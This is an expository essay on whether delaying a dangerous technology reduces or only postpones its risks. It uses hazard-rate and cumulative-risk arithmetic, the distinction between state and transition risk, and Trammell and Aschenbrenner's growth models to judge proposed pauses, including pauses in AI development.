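# Does Delaying a Dangerous Technology Change Its Downstream Risks?

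## What a delay is and what it can change

To delay a technology is to hold back its development or release for a limited time, expecting it to arrive later. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) trace the wish to slow development for the sake of civilization's survival from the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth to the 2023 calls for a pause in artificial intelligence. People usually propose delays because of downstream risk, the chance of serious harm that follows from a capability existing or from people using it. For example, it is a downstream harm if a terrorist group makes a virus from a method published years earlier, but a laboratory accident if the virus leaks from the laboratory that first made it.

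One objection to delay is that if the technology will arrive anyway, holding it back for ten years may only postpone the harm by ten years. A society that would have faced a one-in-ten chance of disaster in 2040 faces the same chance in 2050, and goes without the technology's benefits in the meantime. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) presents a model in which a year's pause in all science delays the "time of perils", the era in which new technology makes catastrophe more likely, by a year. In the model, the pause also sets medicine back by part of a year, so people still alive when it takes effect are somewhat more likely to die of natural causes.

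The same problem arises in reverse with proposals to speed up progress. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines all kinds of progress running one year ahead of schedule. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, people swap a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the final, probably higher, quality. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through an invention that leads to extinction soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year sooner and people lose a year. By the same reasoning, a general one-year delay gains humanity a year when progress causes the danger. That extra year has some value, but the delay doesn't make the danger any less likely to strike eventually.

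Ord's thought experiment shifts the timing of all of civilization's development at once. Real delays hold back one or a few technologies while everything else continues, so they can change the downstream risks as well as postpone them.

### Three things a delay can alter

A delay can change when a technology arrives, which other technologies arrive before it, and who gets it first.

Delaying a dangerous technology does little by itself to change its risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a world that faces a series of dangerous experiments, each with the same risk no matter when someone runs it. In that world, delaying the experiments doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, and only skipping the later ones would lower it. A delay helps if the world prepares in the meantime, and hurts if the world's position gets worse. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes two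 ways slowing AI could do net harm. It could create a hardware overhang, where computing power piles up during the delay and lets developers leap ahead once it ends. Risk from other dangerous technologies could also accumulate while the world waits.

A delay can change the total risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. At one step of the argument, Bostrom prefers that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or ubiquitous surveillance come before advanced nanotechnology. Both are dangerous, but the world would have to face those dangers sooner or later, and either might remove the risks of nanotechnology, which would do little to reduce theirs. Delaying nanotechnology could then lower the total risk even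 though all of these technologies still arrive. The general policy of putting protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones is called differential technology development.

It also matters who is delayed. One step in Bostrom's chain of argument is the worry that if responsible people refrain from developing nanotechnology, irresponsible people will develop it instead. The next step is that if the responsible developers are already ahead, extra funding only gets them there sooner and leaves less time to prepare. One party can also impose a delay on another. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) points to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guesses that copying ASML's technology might take well over a decade.

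These effects can offset each other. Suppose one country stops work on a method for engineering viruses while its rivals continue, and the method arrives a year later as a result. Vaccine researchers gain a year, but a less careful government gets the method first. Whether the delay reduced the risk depends on whether the extra year of vaccine research lowers the risk more than the less careful government raises it, which can't be determined from general facts about delays.

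### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

The gravest downstream risks are existential. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord defines these as risks of irrevocably destroying humanity's long-term potential, such as by extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Most downstream harms are far smaller, but economists' arithmetic for existential risk applies to any catastrophe that can happen only once, and we can use it to state the puzzle about delay precisely.

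The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Add up the hazard rate over all future time and the result is cumulative risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner picture as the area under the hazard curve. If X stands for cumulative risk and S for the probability of never having a catastrophe, then

S = e^(−X)

where e is about 2.718. When X is small it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe: an X of 0.02 means a chance of about 2 percent. Large values behave differently. X can exceed 1, and S then gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it.

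If a technology brings a hazard of 2 percent a year for fifty years, until the world learns to live with it safely, X is 50 × 0.02 = 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. A ten-year delay that changes nothing else only postpones those fifty years, so the technology still contributes 1 to X. Other dangers continue during the wait, and at 0.2 percent a year they add 0.02, which lowers survival to 36 percent. If researchers use the ten years to develop protections that cut the dangerous period from fifty years to forty, X falls to 0.82 and survival rises to 44 percent. A delay therefore improves the chance of survival only if it changes the shape of the curve enough to outweigh the risk added by waiting.

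Under this formula, the probability of survival is above zero only if X is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero eventually. If the world stops all technological development at a level with any constant hazard above zero, it will therefore eventually suffer a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again, and if this happened enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

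Recent models of AI development use the same arithmetic. The baseline in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if nobody slows down, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Half of that hazard is state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition, and half is transition risk, which developers run in moving to a new one. A pause stops the transition risk, while the state risk continues but shrinks as safety knowledge grows. The model also places three quarters of the total hazard in the last three months of a full-speed development period, so the value of a pause depends heavily on its timing. In the month-by-month calculation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month of pause helps only if the safety knowledge gained in it reduces the future hazard by more than the month of waiting adds.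 The 75 percent is an assumption of these models, so they can show only how the value of a pause varies for a given level of danger.

### The technological completion conjecture

The puzzle rests on the premise that the technology will arrive anyway. The best-known form of this premise is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which appears in his 2014 book on superintelligence and, in its fullest wording, in an earlier paper, *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009). According to the conjecture, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide.

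The reasoning is that research across many fields makes neglected technologies easier to develop. Even if nobody funds a particular line of work for decades, instruments improve and general understanding grows, until an indirect route opens up or the direct route becomes so easy that it takes very little effort. On this view, short-run research priorities affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

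Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even endless effort would never achieve it. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. One can also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop before the work is complete, in which case its condition would not be met. The 2014 talk gives a looser condition, "unless civilization collapses".

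If the conjecture and its condition both hold, no delay can keep a capability out of the world for good. In the talk, Bostrom concludes that we can choose only the order in which humanity confronts the dangers. Timing matters so much to people who accept the conjecture because they think it is most of what anyone can change. But the 2009 paper says that the outcome may also depend on the social, legal and cultural setting in which a technology appears, and that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

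People often use the conjecture to claim more than it supports. It sets no date, and a technology that arrives in three hundred years satisfies it as well as one that arrives in ten, so it cannot show that a particular delay is futile. Showing that would require a further claim about motives. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reports that scientists and their public advocates often argue that the more powerful the capabilities a line of research promises, the surer we can be that somebody, somewhere, will want to pursue it. Nielsen replies that a technology's commercial appeal can change. Public opposition did not stop nuclear power as a whole, but Nielsen thinks it plausibly stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

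### Delays, bans and changes of design

Unlike a permanent ban, a delay ends, at least on paper. This difference matters most for transition risk. If the danger lies in running an experiment, never running it removes the danger, but running it later does not. For risks that already exist, however, stopping permanently may prolong the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note in a later version of their paper that most models of the tradeoff between growth and risk treat stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that this assumption fails once any risky technology exists, because further development may bring the remedy.

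People also evade bans. Nielsen quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom argues that a ban nobody could evade would be extremely difficult to achieve, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. How much evasion matters depends on the harm. A regulation that most producers obey may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. Nielsen still finds the paper too dismissive, since locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. In practice, an imperfect ban on a technology that many people want is likely to work as a delay of uncertain length, and it can be judged as one.

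Redesigning a technology to make it safer is different from delaying it, and may not change when it arrives. Bostrom argues that a small group opposing nanotechnology funding can slow the field only a little, and that it earns the dislike of nanotechnologists and perhaps a reputation among other scientists for being against science. He suggests the group might do better to befriend the researchers and persuade them to add safeguards. Convergence Analysis, a research group, says more generally that slowing risky work tends to meet more resistance than advancing something protective. Delay and redesign can go together, and often the best reason for a delay is that the safeguards are not ready. But the delay adds nothing if engineers can finish them before release anyway.

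### Reversible harm and lock-in

People can stop some harms once they notice them. For example, when a regulator withdraws a medicine with a bad side effect, no new patients suffer from it. With harms like this, experience with the technology helps make it safer, so the case for delay depends on whether it would work better than releasing the product, watching closely and correcting mistakes fast.

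Other harms cannot be corrected afterwards. Lock-in is a political or social condition that is very hard to reverse. *What is lock in* quotes a 2023 definition by Stafforini and Vandermerwe, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, and *Here Are The Pathways* specifies centuries, millennia or longer. Extinction trivially meets the definition, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, even if everyone were still alive. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of work by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists several developments that might have such lasting effects, including a global concentration of power, institutions enforced by advanced AI, and the ability of people to modify themselves permanently. MacAskill is not very confident that any of them will happen.

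As with extinction, the main concern with lock-in is whether it ever happens, so the same hazard-rate arithmetic applies if "catastrophe" means the start of the lasting condition. Ord notes that if a totalitarian regime permanently lowered the quality of life, the question would be whether progress changes the date of its onset. Unlike extinction, though, lock-in can be better or worse, and Ord observes in his chapter that early actions may decide which of several lasting states a society ends up in. Ten more years before lock-in are valuable if institutions and values improve in that time, but if they are getting worse, waiting could make a worse set permanent.

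### Questions to ask of a proposed delay

Anyone judging a proposed delay should ask, in this order:

1. Does the risk come from having the technology, so that it builds up year after year, or from introducing it?
2. What will improve during the wait, and will that outweigh whatever gets worse?
3. Which other technologies will arrive before the delayed one, and will they make it safer or more dangerous?
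4. Who will get the capability first if some developers wait and others do not?
5. Will the delay hold in practice for as long as its purpose requires?

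## Does the risk come from having the technology or from introducing it?

Nuclear arsenals carry a state risk, because each year that countries keep them adds another chance of nuclear war. The world runs the risk of a dangerous experiment only once, when somebody does it. Bostrom calls this second kind a step risk, and Ord calls it a transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the wiki entry *State vs. step risk*, Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence*, although a few earlier mentions exist.

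Most natural threats to humanity are state risks, which build up over time. An asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody tries to deflect it. Transition risk depends on whether the world introduces the technology and how carefully it does so, so waiting does not directly change it.

Many technologies carry risk both when they are introduced and for as long as people have them. The first team to engineer a new virus might let it escape, and once the method is public, somebody could misuse it in any later year. A delay affects these two risks differently, so anyone who wants to delay such a technology should estimate them separately.

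### An example with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year

Suppose a capability will arrive in 2030 and bring a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year until the world has adequate protection in 2060. The protection gap, the time from the capability's arrival to adequate protection, is 30 years. Cumulative risk is 30 × 0.002 = 0.06, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.06), or 5.8 percent.

Now suppose governments delay the capability until 2040. If the protection still arrives in 2060, perhaps because researchers are developing it for other reasons, the gap shrinks to twenty years and the chance of catastrophe falls to 3.9 percent. But if researchers can't start on the protection until they have the capability to study, and the work takes thirty years, the protection arrives in 2070, the gap is as long as before and the risk is still 5.8 percent. Real cases probably fall between these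 two.

If the danger is instead a 5 percent chance that the first use goes wrong, delaying it from 2030 to 2040 doesn't change that chance unless somebody uses the ten years to make the first use safer.

| Source of the risk | No delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| State risk, protection on a fixed date | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| State risk, protection slips six months for each year of delay | 5.8% | 4.9% |
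| State risk, protection always thirty years after the capability | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| One-off risk of 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One-off risk of 5%, plus state risk with protection on a fixed date | 10.5% | 8.7% |

These figures leave out background risk and the benefits people miss while they wait. They all apply to holding back one capability before it exists. If all research instead slowed to half speed after the capability arrived, the protection would take sixty years to develop rather than thirty, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 11.3 percent.

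### Faster or slower along a fixed path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model covers general changes of speed like that last one. It assumes that the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the overall level of technology, A. Each level includes dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as the ability to detect new diseases and make vaccines. Technology keeps advancing, so the world passes through every level exactly once.

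Because each level comes only once, one can add up the hazard level by level instead of year by year, which is the key step in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of development, and dividing by it gives the time the world spends at each level. Suppose one stretch of development carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a year. If the world takes forty years to cross it, that adds 0.2 to cumulative risk. At twice the speed, it takes twenty years and adds 0.1.

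Moving faster along the path therefore can't raise cumulative risk, because the world passes through the same levels, with the same hazards, and spends less time at each. If X is infinite, making eventual catastrophe certain, a temporary speed-up makes no difference, but a permanent one might make X finite.

A speed-up might look riskier than it is to people living through it. If technology is currently making the world more dangerous, faster progress brings the more dangerous years forward, and people see the hazard rate rise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask in their slides whether this creates an "illusion of risky growth". They also point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Someone who cares only about the next twenty years has good reason to delay the more dangerous levels of technology until after that.

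The effect of a pause on cumulative risk also depends on what happens when it ends. Suppose the world freezes all technology for five years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, when it would otherwise have moved on to levels averaging 0.11 percent. If development picks up where it stopped, the freeze adds five years at 0.1 percent, or 0.005, to cumulative risk. If technology instead jumps back to its old path, the freeze replaces five years at 0.11 percent with five at 0.1 percent, and cumulative risk falls by 0.0005. So under pure state risk, catching up quickly after a pause improves the chance of survival. The worry about an overhang makes sense only if the jump itself is dangerous, which is a transition risk.

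A permanent freeze is the worst case because a constant annual risk makes catastrophe eventually certain, though it may take a very long time. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving is 90 percent over a century and 37 percent over a thousand years. This is therefore a strong objection to a permanent freeze but a weak one to a ten-year pause.

### How wealth may raise spending on safety

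This simple model doesn't guarantee that the hazard will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, anyone who speeds it up for the sake of safety is acting on "blind hope".

They think rising wealth is a better reason. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes worth more to them, so they will give up more consumption to be safe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes two earlier models with this feature, by the economist Charles Jones (2016) and Aschenbrenner (2020). Inventors in these models choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and a society that gets rich enough shifts towards safety even though this slows economic growth.

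If danger increases while people are poor and decreases once they are rich, a graph of it looks like an upside-down U. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one.

In the version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a planner chooses a policy x between 0 and 1, the share of possible consumption that society actually enjoys. At x = 1 society gives up nothing for safety. Consumption is A × x, and

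hazard rate = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and policy stays the same, the hazard doubles. But suppose society keeps its consumption where it was and puts the whole gain into safety. Then x halves, which cuts the hazard to a quarter, and the net effect is half the original hazard. They assume that β is larger than α so that society can always do this. If it could not, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, and they count that as destroying civilization by other means.

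The planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future. At first people are poor and the discounted future isn't worth much, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later the sacrifice becomes worthwhile, so the planner lowers x below 1 and the hazard starts to fall.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption is worth as much to the rich as to the poor, and above 1 it is worth less to the rich. If γ is 1 or below, even the planner's best policy lowers the hazard too slowly for civilization to have any chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

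A planner who expects faster growth has a more valuable future to protect, so they may accept stricter safety rules before the growth arrives. Announcing a long slowdown would weaken this motive.

#### The simulation

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year, chosen to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. It peaks around 2049. The chance of survival from the present onwards is about 65 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43.

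Trammell and Aschenbrenner then model a sudden ten-year jump in technology. The jump skips a decade in which the annual hazard would have risen from 0.1 percent to about 0.12 percent, so cumulative risk falls by 0.011 and the probability of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

Delay has nearly the opposite effect. Freezing all technology at today's level for ten years and then resuming adds 0.01 to cumulative risk. This lowers the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points, which is small compared with a 35 percent chance of catastrophe. If people used the freeze to make improvements that cut all later hazards by 2.5 percent, the chance of survival would be slightly higher than without the freeze.

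A decade makes so little difference because the danger lasts for centuries. With these parameters, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, while consumption keeps growing by 0.8 percent a year. A lasting slowdown is much more serious. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the exponent would have to be above 5 for civilization to have any chance of surviving forever.

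Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters behind the 65 percent figure to make the curve easy to see, so the figure is not a forecast. They also acknowledge an unappealing feature of the simulation: the hazard rises only while society makes no sacrifices for safety. Real societies already make some. They say a small change to the hazard formula would fix this without affecting the long run.

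The size of the effect also depends on Stern's figure for annual risk. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggests that Stern exaggerated it at least tenfold. If so, a ten-year freeze would add 0.001 or less to cumulative risk.

### When safety improves with the calendar

So far, safety has come from technology, either directly or through wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample in which it comes from the passage of time. The hazard is A × x, as before a product of technology and policy, but no planner chooses x. It simply follows

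x = (1 + t)^(−2)

where t is time. This could represent policies and tools that get better every year however fast other technology moves.

Let technology grow as A = (1 + t)^k, where a higher k means faster growth. The hazard is then (1 + t)^(k−2), and cumulative risk is 1 ÷ (1 − k) as long as k is below 1. With no growth (k = 0), cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. At k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival falls to 13.5 percent. At k = 1.5, technology grows too fast for safety to keep up, so cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Stagnation is therefore the safest of the three cases in this model, although it is fatal in the fixed-path model.

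The models disagree about whether protection arrives on a fixed date or a fixed time after the technology is introduced. Someone who says that society needs time to adapt is in effect claiming that protection improves as time passes, even before the technology is introduced. That might be true of diplomacy between rival powers or of training inspectors. It is less plausible for defences that depend on new instruments, because a general slowdown would delay those too. Anyone proposing a delay should say which protections they are relying on and what would make them improve.

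### When the danger lies in development

Jones's 2016 model treats technological progress as a game of Russian roulette, in which each equal proportional increase in technology carries the same chance of disaster, however quickly it happens. If every doubling carries a 1 percent risk, ten doublings carry 9.6 percent, whether they take one century or five. Delay therefore doesn't reduce the total risk, but stopping for good after five doublings would limit it to 4.9 percent. If the marginal utility of consumption falls fast enough (γ above 1), the model's planner eventually stops, because a rich enough society has little to gain from more technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to Bostrom's metaphor of humanity drawing inventions like balls from an urn, one of which might destroy it.

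Risk might also depend on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). With everything else fixed, halving the speed multiplies the hazard in any given year by 2^(−ζ), but it takes twice as many years to cover the same ground. The total risk from that stretch of development is therefore multiplied by

2 × 2^(−ζ) = 2^(1−ζ)

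The table applies this to a stretch of development that, at full speed, adds 0.05 to cumulative risk, which means a 4.9 percent chance of catastrophe.

| ζ | Cumulative risk at half speed | Chance of catastrophe at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (speed has no effect on the yearly hazard) | 2 times as high | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 6.8% |
| 1 (Russian roulette) | unchanged | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as high | 3.5% |
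| 2 | half as high | 2.5% |

If ζ is above 1, running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. This could easily happen, because a laboratory that has a near miss can redesign its next experiment only if that experiment isn't already running.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the result changes again when a planner sets policy. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief speed-up lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), which is 5 with their simulation's parameters. This threshold is above 1 because the planner responds to faster and riskier development with stricter policy. Before the sacrifices begin, the threshold is still 1.

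They warn that their formula exaggerates this benefit because it assumes safety measures can cover any number of experiments at no extra cost. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to catch pandemics early, but wrong for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. They also say their model is not a thorough study of transition risk, and that in other plausible models policy probably wouldn't make speed safer.

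A commenter on Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) suggested that halting growth would remove most of today's existential risk. The commenter started from Ord's estimate of a roughly 19 percent chance of man-made existential catastrophe over the next century, removed the risks from future AI and unforeseen technologies, reduced the risk from engineered pandemics, and was left with between 0.3 and 4 percent.

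Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies that don't exist yet, so it provides little evidence about the current hazard rate. Trammell guessed that if the current rate is 1 percent a century, most of it comes from existing nuclear stockpiles, climate instability and so on, and halting growth would lower it only to about 0.8 percent.

These positions are more compatible than they look. Stopping research today might hardly change this year's danger but avoid most of the danger later in the century. A temporary delay, however, avoids those later dangers only if the world is better prepared when they arrive. Trammell's illustrative rate is also so low, at 0.8 percent a century, that a frozen world would take about 8,700 years to reach an even chance of catastrophe.

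#### The December 2025 version

In December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that speeding up technology typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or if speed itself adds enough danger. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, they instead ask which rate of technological growth minimizes risk, and answer that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

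The new version also covers the case where the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (ζ above 1 in the earlier notation), according to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. Faster growth then shortens the exposure to state risk but adds transition risk, so the safest rate may be finite. It is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

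Suppose a dangerous stretch of development takes fifty years at normal speed, with a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, which adds 0.05 to cumulative risk. Suppose also that the development itself adds a transition risk of 0.2, and that ζ is 2, so transition risk is proportional to speed. The total is 0.25. At half speed, the state risk doubles to 0.1 and the transition risk halves to 0.1, so the total falls to 0.2. At quarter speed, the state risk is 0.2 and the transition risk is 0.05, so the total returns to 0.25 and the benefit of slowing down is lost.

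For anyone considering a delay, it is more useful to separate state risk, which comes from having the technology, from transition risk, which comes from introducing it. This distinction leaves open whether the world is now moving faster or slower than the safest rate, because the answer depends on how the two risks compare and how strongly speed affects transition risk. The general argument that stagnation is dangerous can't settle that question.

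### One path and one planner

The fixed-path result applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this limit, writing that supporting vaccine research while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of science. The result is therefore an argument against delays so broad that they also hold back protections, but not directly against most proposed delays, which single out one technology.

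They also do not object to regulation. In their model, one of the main ways growth lowers risk is by making society willing to adopt strict rules on the use of dangerous technologies sooner.

The assumption of a single planner is harder to defend. Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, criticized Aschenbrenner's early draft for treating safety policy as if all humanity decided together how much consumption to give up. Shulman, whom a commenter quotes in the discussion of the draft, thinks this assumes away nearly all of the problem. He argues that a world that made decisions this way would not have built nuclear arsenals to use against itself, and would have invested enough after SARS to stop COVID-19 quickly. In reality, even the largest countries bear only a small part of the harm they risk causing, and politicians think about their own careers and terms in office. States also build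 dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may do so however rich they are.

Shulman argues that the world could have both very low risk and high consumption if it solved these problems, and that if they remain unsolved, the level of consumption isn't what matters.

Trammell agreed that the world spends too little on preventing catastrophe, but disagreed about the main reason. Safety benefits other countries, but it also benefits future generations, who can't pay for it, and Trammell thought neglecting them was the larger problem. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as its own people, it might be willing to pay about ten times as much to reduce the risk. If it cared about its future citizens as much as its present ones, the increase would be many times larger. Shulman answered that caring about the long run can also make rivalry worse, since control of the future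 becomes a bigger prize. For example, while the United States was the only nuclear power, some scientists argued for a preemptive war because they feared lasting totalitarianism.

In the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefits of faster growth. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal, even for governments that discount the future at ordinary rates. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slower technology can lower cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner.

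That seems a fair statement of the condition, but it may not be hard to meet. States have competed throughout recorded history, and Shulman's examples suggest that this competition severely reduces safety. But Shulman's objection doesn't show that slowing down would help. If rivals keep their arsenals and go on threatening each other during a general slowdown, the world spends longer in danger. Slowing down helps if the rivals use the time to reach agreements, or if the delayed technology would have made their rivalry deadlier.

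Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to develop artificial general intelligence. They find that giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival earlier, but can raise or lower the risk of doom depending on the circumstances. The risk in their model depends on market structure and institutions as well as technical factors, so a planner's optimal response to danger is a poor guide to what competing firms will do.

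### The dispute over the time of perils

The case for hurrying through a dangerous period assumes that we will be safe afterwards. Many writers on existential risk believe in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this, and finds that these writers mostly assert it without much argument.

According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but not a good enough one. In Aschenbrenner's early model, consumption drives the risk, so a society can make itself safer by consuming less and spending more on safety. Thorstad thinks the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If so, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

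*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, part of a series examining the draft, defends the early model on this point by arguing that ideas in research papers do no direct damage, and that a civilization could safely know how to build nuclear weapons if it never built any. It describes this judgement as speculative. The argument also fits some technologies better than others, since a published recipe for a virus is dangerous in a way that a published design for a missile is not.

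Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. Technology now raises the hazard directly, and the planner's policy can still lower it, which answers the specific complaint about consumption. But to reach a safe future, the new model assumes that society can always buy enough safety with the gains from growth (β above α) and that it eventually chooses to. Someone who doubts the time of perils can doubt either assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have explained how the danger could end, but whether it will depends on real technologies and governments.

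Another reply to Thorstad is that lasting safety doesn't have to be certain. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at perhaps 5 or 10 percent, which is enough to make reducing today's risk worthwhile for people who value an extremely long future. A similar argument supports faster growth in the fixed-path model, since growing faster helps if lasting safety is possible and can't make catastrophe more likely if it is certain anyway.

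But this argument depends only on whether civilization survives forever, not on how long it lasts if it doesn't. Benjamin Todd raised this point in the forum discussion, asking whether people should care about the expected number of lives instead. Aschenbrenner answered that a world where humanity lasts for ages is worth far more than one that is sure to end in catastrophe, but said he wanted to think more about doomed worlds that still have a fairly long future.

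Trammell and Aschenbrenner later confirmed that if γ is below 1, so that catastrophe is certain, faster growth can shorten civilization's life expectancy. A world whose annual risk of catastrophe stays at 0.1 percent lasts a thousand years on average, while one that advances quickly to a constant 0.5 percent lasts about two hundred. If Thorstad is right that the danger may never pass, slowing down could delay the catastrophe by centuries even though it can't prevent it.

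## What has to improve during a delay

A delay lowers a transition risk only if somebody uses the time. Engineers can make the technology safer, researchers can find out what harm it does, governments can set up institutions to control it, and other developers can build protection against it. Each may depend on time, money, or having the technology to study.

Some improvements, such as trust between rival governments, mostly take time. A bigger budget won't hurry them much, so a delay helps directly.

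Other improvements mostly require money or political attention. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) describes a proposal by Hadfield and Clark for private AI regulators, which governments would license and judge by results such as the rate of fraudulent transactions. It also suggests a digital library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people could later expose AI forgeries. A delay won't produce either one without funding, which governments could provide without delaying anything.

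Safety research often needs the technology itself, or something close to it. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, progress in AI alignment, the research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, slows as researchers finish the easier problems and speeds up as more researchers join. The work also becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer and researchers can better guess how it will be built. The paper guesses that these effects roughly balance, so each year of research removes about one percentage point of risk. A reviewer doubted this, and would be very surprised if reducing the risk from 50 to 49 percent took about as long as reducing it from 2 to 1 percent.

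### A rule for how long to wait

Suppose that introducing a technology today carries a risk p of catastrophe, and that safety work lowers this risk at a steady yearly rate k. While the world waits, it bears a background risk of h a year from everything else, which a successful introduction would remove. The total risk after waiting T years is then about

p × e^(−kT) + h × T

The first part shrinks with waiting and the second part grows. Another year is worth waiting as long as it removes more transition risk than it adds background risk. At time T the transition risk is falling by k × p × e^(−kT) a year, and setting this equal to h gives the best wait:

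T = ln(kp ÷ h) ÷ k

This holds if kp is greater than h. If it isn't, even the first year of waiting does more harm than good, so the best wait is zero.

If the transition risk starts at 10 percent, safety progress reduces it at a rate of 10 percent a year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, total risk is lowest after a wait of 23 years. By then the transition risk has fallen to 1 percent and the background risk has added up to 2.3 percent, for a total of about 3.3 percent. After a century the transition risk would be almost zero, but the accumulated background risk would bring the total back to roughly 10 percent.

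The table keeps p and h the same and varies only the rate of safety progress.

| Safety progress per year | Best wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 10% |
| 2% | 35 years | 8.5% |
| 5% | 32 years | 5.2% |
| 10% | 23 years | 3.3% |
| 20% | 15 years | 2.0% |
| 50% | 8 years | 1.0% |

When the rate of safety progress is 1 percent, waiting gains nothing. Above that rate, the longest waits come with slow progress, because the benefit takes decades to build up, and it builds up sooner when progress is fast. A long recommended delay is therefore often a sign that safety work is going badly. Doubling the rate from 10 to 20 percent cuts both the risk and the wait, which is a good reason to fund safety research whether or not anyone agrees to a delay.

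The rule adds the two risks together, which is accurate only when both are small. The exact chance of survival is e^(−hT) × (1 − p × e^(−kT)), and it is highest at

T = ln(p(k + h) ÷ h) ÷ k

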